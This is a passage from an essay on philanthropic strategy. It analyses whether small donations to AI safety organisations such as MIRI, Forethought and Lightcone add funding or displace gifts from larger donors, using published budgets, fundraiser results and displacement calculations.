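| The organization has little useful work left (s = 0.16) | 0.568 | 43% | 65% | 86% |
| Displaced money waits a year and loses 30% of its value (b = 0.56) | 0.64 | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| The director does all the fundraising (r = 0.40) | 1.00 | None | 38% | 75% |

As the last row shows, the fundraising savings in Zvi's argument would have to reach 40 cents on every displaced dollar for the gift to match an alternative worth 1. Savings that large are plausible for a tiny organization but not for one with fundraising staff.

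Counting the same dollar twice makes a surplus gift look better than it is. An organization might tell a donor that her $1,000 will pay for extra research and also spare it from raising $1,000, but the gift can't do both. If the organization spends the whole gift on extra research, it still has to raise its usual budget, and the gift is worth 0.70 per dollar. If it asks other donors for $1,000 less, there is no extra research, and the gift is worth 0.84 per dollar. Adding the two gives 1.54, nearly twice the true value in the main example. The terms (1 − f) and f prevent this error because each dollar appears in only one of them.

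The largest uncertainty is usually in *a*, the value of the alternative. A donor who picks the most impressive of several unfamiliar groups will tend to pick one she has overrated. Suppose her alternative is worth 1.6 if she has judged it correctly and only 0.4 if she hasn't. Its expected value is still higher than that of the surplus gift in the main example if she has at least a 32% chance of being right. So even a quite risky alternative can be the better choice.

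Finding the better choice also takes time. If a is 1, that choice is worth $216 on a $1,000 gift. A donor who could instead earn and donate $50 an hour would lose that gain after a little over four hours of research. On a $25,000 gift the gain is $5,400, enough to justify more than 100 hours of research.

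## AI safety organizations at different levels of funding

A donor can learn a good deal about MIRI in four hours of research, because it publishes its budget, reserve target and audited accounts. In December 2025 it asked the public for $6 million. By June 2026 it had $16.3 million in new money, so its donors can now ask what their gifts achieved.

### MIRI's earlier surplus

MIRI had once before received more than it needed. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced that one long-time supporter would give $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025. The donation totaled $15.6 million, and MIRI spent at most $7.7 million a year during that period. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025.

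The money relieved fundraising pressure almost completely. MIRI's *Financial Statements* list $22,430 in fundraising costs for 2024, out of total spending of $6.5 million. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. After that push, the surplus let MIRI scale back its research, rethink its strategy and turn to warning the public without first having to persuade new donors. In mid-2024 it had expected its reserve to fall below two years of spending, but MIRI (2024) reported that expenses had been lower than planned.

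MIRI's case supports Zvi's view that secure organizations can take risks and abandon what isn't working. But some of the money went unspent for years, partly because the donor had scheduled it that way, and people who gave for mathematical research may have paid for a book campaign instead. Because MIRI hadn't appealed for donations in six years, it also didn't know how many of its past donors would pay for its new work when it needed money again.

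### The December fundraiser

MIRI (2025) set out to raise $6 million because it expected to end 2025 with $10 million and wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years at its budget of about $8 million a year. It sought $4.4 million from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million of that dollar for dollar.

MIRI already had $10 million in the bank, enough to operate for 15 months. Its 2026 budget was covered, but its reserve was well below target.

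About 350 donors gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Their gifts secured the full match and brought the fundraiser's total to $3.4 million. MIRI calls them small donors, but about 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more. If the other 300 averaged $1,000, those 50 averaged about $30,000.

MIRI received most of the money late, with $514,853 arriving before December 25 and $1,287,584 on or after that date, including $582,427 on December 31. Partway through the month, one observer extended the trend and predicted about $368,000 in donations by the deadline, a fifth of the final figure. A donor who looked at the running total then would have badly misjudged how much of the match others would claim.

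Even MIRI didn't know the total when the fundraiser closed. Its January count was just over $1.6 million, and cheques in the post, employers' matching gifts and other late payments added about $200,000. Someone who gave $1,000 on New Year's Eve could reasonably believe, based on the January count, that her gift had drawn another $1,000 from the matching fund. But the final total exceeded the matching limit by $202,437, so MIRI would have received the whole match without her gift.

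The match seems to have been genuine. Someone who works part-time for the fund said that any unclaimed money would go back to Jaan Tallinn. The same person guessed that if MIRI had asked for an ordinary grant instead, the fund would have given it a little less.

### Did the small gifts displace a large one?

As of the January count, MIRI was about $2.8 million short of its fundraising goal. That month an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to cover the shortfall, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

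The anonymous gift is so close in size to the gap that it looks like funging. If so, each unmatched $1,000 from a small donor let the anonymous donor give $1,000 less. Each matched $1,000 let them give $2,000 less, because it also brought in $1,000 from the matching fund. MIRI would have ended up with the same amount without the small donations.

In that case, the value of a matched gift depends on what the anonymous donor did with the $2,000. If they gave it to other projects worth 0.8 per dollar, and the fund's $1,000 would also have gone to projects worth 0.8, the small donor's gift was worth 0.8 per dollar. If they kept the $2,000, her gift achieved nothing and diverted $1,000 from the fund's other uses.

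But the small gifts may have attracted the large one. MIRI hadn't asked the public for money since changing its strategy, and 195 of its donors were new. Their gifts might have reassured a rich supporter who had doubts about the new work. The table compares three ways the anonymous donor might have behaved if small donors had given only $1 million. It uses the January count, which puts the total MIRI raised at $6.1 million, including the anonymous gift.

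| What the anonymous donor would have done | Their gift | MIRI's total | What MIRI gained from the last $600,000 in small gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled whatever gap remained | $4.1 million | $6.1 million | Nothing |
| Given $2.9 million regardless | $2.9 million | $4.9 million | $1.2 million |
| Given nothing to a weak campaign | Nothing | $2 million | $4.1 million |

The displacement share is 1 in the first row, −1 in the second (because of the match), and about −5.8 in the third.

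The size of the gift and its stated purpose fit the first row best. However, a donor willing to fill a gap of $2.8 million might not have filled one of $4 million. Nobody can settle this from the published figures, because they show what the donor gave at only one total. The donor could say what they would have given at another, but they might not be sure.

Moskovitz's $10 million, added to the $10 million MIRI expected to have, would have taken the reserve past the $16 million target without any other gift. So with hindsight, MIRI didn't need the small gifts to reach its target unless they influenced Moskovitz, and nothing MIRI has published shows whether they did.

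A small donor couldn't have predicted this in December, but she could have suspected that someone would help. The employee who commented on the fundraiser also wrote that MIRI had a sense that some allies would fund specific projects if it fell short. At least one outsider guessed during the campaign that MIRI had other backers it could turn to.

The two large gifts also saved MIRI a great deal of work, since it had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money after missing its target. In 2025, it spent $86,223 on fundraising and recorded about $2.3 million in contributions and grants, a cost of 3.8 cents per dollar. At that rate, raising the missing $2.6 million would have cost about $98,000, and a $1,000 gift saved $38. The true cost of raising the $2.6 million would probably have been higher, since the easiest donors had already given and the accounts rely on estimates of how staff divided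 their time.

### Is MIRI overfunded now?

MIRI says the donations roughly tripled its reserves and put it in a very strong position for the next few years. The donations and the $10 million it expected to have at the end of 2025 add up to $26.3 million. That was $10.3 million above its target, but MIRI has been spending throughout 2026, and whether it ends the year with a surplus depends on how fast it grows. The table leaves out investment returns and any other income.

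| | Spending stays at $8 million a year | Spending rises to $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve at the end of 2026 | $18.3 million | $16.3 million |
| Two-year target | $16 million | $20 million |
| Difference | $2.3 million above | $3.7 million below |

Faster hiring can turn a surplus into a shortfall because it raises both spending and the reserve target. If an organization aims to keep two years of spending in reserve, a new permanent post at $200,000 a year requires $600,000 by the end of its first year, $200,000 for the salary and $400,000 for the reserve. By this rule, MIRI could truthfully tell donors that it needed more money while holding over $16 million, though a donor who thinks one year of reserves is enough would disagree.

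By late 2026, MIRI had started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and was giving away 1,000 copies of its leaders' book. It had not announced another fundraiser in its recent updates. This suggests it was using its money and didn't urgently need more.

A $1,000 gift to MIRI would probably go into its reserve, where it would cover about 66 minutes of spending. It might grow before MIRI spends it. At the end of 2025, MIRI held $9.3 million of its $12.1 million in financial assets as shares. Its investments earned $1.8 million that year, more than the $1.5 million it recorded in contributions.

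Holding reserves in shares is risky for an AI safety organization, though, because a crash in AI companies could reduce donors' wealth and the value of the reserves at the same time. If MIRI's shares had fallen by 40%, it would have lost $3.7 million, or more than five months of spending. The earlier argument that reserves survive a crash holds only if the organization keeps them in something safer than shares.

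### The AI Futures Project

In the spring of 2025, the AI Futures Project (2025) asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to keep operating until the end of 2026 and hire up to five people. By September it had $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, which left it $210,000 short of the $4.7 million.

The fund also offered to match the next $500,000. If donors had claimed all of it, the group would have received $1 million, nearly five times its remaining funding gap. A match can therefore draw money to an organization that has little left to pay for, so it isn't a reliable sign of need.

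Zvi's entry for the group two months later listed no funding need, but it described a budget that ran to the end of 2026, so a donor can learn little from it about 2027. In late 2026 the AI Futures Project listed seven staff, up from five, and was still accepting donations without naming a target. It said its money came mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

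The group is probably now well-funded, because it has large backers who would cover a shortfall, so a $1,000 gift would probably let one of them give a little less. Some early donors knew this, including the person who approved the group's appeal on Manifund, who gave a small amount while expecting large funders to provide plenty. That donor argued that independent gifts diversify an organization's income. This is a good reason to seek 100 new donors, but a single $1,000 gift is about 0.02% of what the group had raised by September 2025.

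Wanting to reward Daniel Kokotajlo's past decisions is a separate reason to give, and its strength depends on the case for retrospective funding, not on the group's budget.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Zvi, who has longstanding ties to Lightcone, puts its costs at about $3 million a year, part of which it covers by renting out its venue, Lighthaven. He thinks it could make excellent use of more than ten times as much, by paying off its mortgage, buying neighbouring buildings and eventually opening other sites.

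None of the three meanings of "well-funded" clearly fits Lightcone. It has a valuable venue, but it can't use the building to pay salaries, and it owes money on the property. It launched another fundraiser in December 2025. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) argued that institutions had cut their support for political reasons rather than doubts about its work. Habryka runs Lightcone and was asking for donations, so his claim needs confirmation. If he is right, a small gift displaces little institutional money.

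A donation to Lightcone may displace other individuals' money. After an earlier appeal, one donor said they would have given much more if they had thought less money was available from others. If many of Lightcone's supporters think this way, f is well above zero even without a foundation.

A $1,000 gift would cover about three hours of Lightcone's costs. If its operating budget were full, it could still use the money to reduce its debt. As a hypothetical example, suppose its mortgage charges 6% interest and has 20 years left. Paying off $1,000 now would save $60 a year and remove a $1,000 payment at the end. At the earlier rates of 10% for delay and 5% for closure or a change of course, those savings are worth about $380 today. If projects lose 30% of their value for each year of delay instead of 10%, the savings are worth about $120. A mortgage gives an organization at least one predictable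 use for surplus money, but not a very good one for a donor who expects advanced AI soon.

Lightcone's need for funding in late 2026 depends on how much its last fundraiser raised and how many events have booked its venue. A donor who last looked at its finances in 2025 would need to check them again.

### Forethought

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two budgets. The baseline for 2026 was $4.1 million and paid for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff. The expansion budget was $5.1 million and paid for 16.02. The extra $1 million paid for another 3.09 staff at about $324,000 each, including their share of other costs, compared with an average of $317,000 on the baseline.

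This means the next hires cost little more than the existing staff. If they are also nearly as good, an additional dollar does almost as much good as the average dollar, and Forethought has plenty of room for more funding. It expected to hire at least three of the applicants it had praised, though an organization in the middle of hiring has reasons to be optimistic about its candidates.

When Forethought made its appeal, it could already cover its baseline spending until mid-December 2026. A donor might have called it well-funded because it had covered the next year, but it was still seeking $2.4 million to continue its baseline spending to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well.

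Coefficient Giving was recommending Forethought to other donors, but Good Ventures had decided it wasn't a good fit. Forethought's head said the private donors it relied on weren't giving enough to fill the gap easily. The field's largest grantmaker can therefore recommend an organization without funding it, and in such cases a small gift displaces less of a large funder's money than the recommendation might suggest.

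If Forethought has raised nothing since that appeal, its baseline funding will run out in mid-December 2026, and $1,000 would pay for about two hours of its work. If it has secured the baseline, $1,000 would pay for a little over a day of one additional person's time. Both uses are part of its planned work.

### ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy

ControlAI, which lobbies governments over the dangers of advanced AI, reportedly accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more. It may have set this minimum only because small gifts take too much time to process, or because staff want to know their donors well. The group was reportedly still raising money when it had this rule, so the rule doesn't show that it was "well-funded" in any of the three senses.

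ControlAI wouldn't accept a $1,000 gift because it is below the organization's minimum, so the donor would have to combine it with other people's gifts. Four people with $25,000 each could reach the minimum, but a hundred people with $1,000 each would need someone to organize them. Either group should first ask whether ControlAI would accept a joint gift.

The Center for AI Policy, which drafted and promoted American AI legislation, had about 30 days of runway left when it appealed for help. One supporter considering a $10,000 gift worried that the Center might close anyway, which would waste the money. It apparently couldn't continue on a smaller scale. The supporter also wondered why the Center had waited so long to ask, and guessed that it had tried institutions first, but still gave the $10,000.

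Suppose an organization in this position needs $500,000, and a donor thinks its appeal is equally likely to raise any amount up to $1 million. If the appeal fails, her $1,000 achieves nothing. It has a 50% chance of succeeding, in which case her money pays for ordinary work, and this is worth $500 in expectation. Her gift also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the total past $500,000 and saving all of the planned work, which is worth another $500. On average, her gift is therefore worth $1,000 of planned work, despite the even chance of failure. If she were sure that the appeal couldn't raise more than $400,000, her gift would be worth nothing. A pledge that is refunded if the appeal fails would protect her in both cases.

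She should also ask why larger funders have refused. Zvi warns that when an obvious opportunity still lacks money, others may have rejected it for a reason. The supporter thought institutions were too nervous about politics, which would make the Center a bargain. But another reader had reservations, and the Center had said its reputation had worsened. If there is a 50% chance that the critics are right and the work has no value, the expected value of the gift falls by half.

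Anyone considering the Center now would first need to check whether it is still operating. MIRI, in contrast, appealed for donations when it had 15 months of runway and still raised $1.8 million from the public. This is mild evidence against Zvi's fear that donors give only to organizations in financial danger, although MIRI also had a famous book and matching funds.

### Questions to ask an organization

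These four questions cover most of what a donor needs to know. She can answer some of them from published accounts and appeals. If she still needs to ask, a short email takes less staff time than a call.

1. How many months could you continue on your unrestricted money, and what date does that figure refer to?

According to its accounts, MIRI had $11.9 million it was free to spend at the end of 2025, enough for just under 19 months at that year's rate of spending. That balance leaves out the $12.9 million that arrived after December, although the auditors signed the accounts in July 2026. A donor who relied on the balance would have underestimated MIRI's runway by more than a year. Money can also run down quickly. Zvi notes that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received major funding in 2024 and was raising money again a year later.

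2. What is the next thing you plan to pay for, how much does it cost, and what is stopping you?

A good answer names a position or a project, as Forethought's did. If the difficulty is finding the right person, more money won't solve it. If the answer is "nothing at the moment", the donor's gift will probably go into the reserve.

3. If you fell short, whom would you ask first, and would you ask them for less if I gave?

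The donor needs to know whether another funder has promised to fill the gap, has filled one before, or merely might. The answer could change within months, since a group with no potential funders in the autumn may have several by the spring. In 2026 EA Funds launched a fund for work on transformative AI, betting that a lot of philanthropic money would soon arrive and that the field had too few organizations to use it.

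4. What did you do the last time you raised more than you needed?

How an organization used extra money in the past is a better guide than its plans for money that hasn't arrived. It might have hired someone, paid off debt, asked for less the next year or raised its reserve target. If it raised the target, the donor should ask whether it will do so again.
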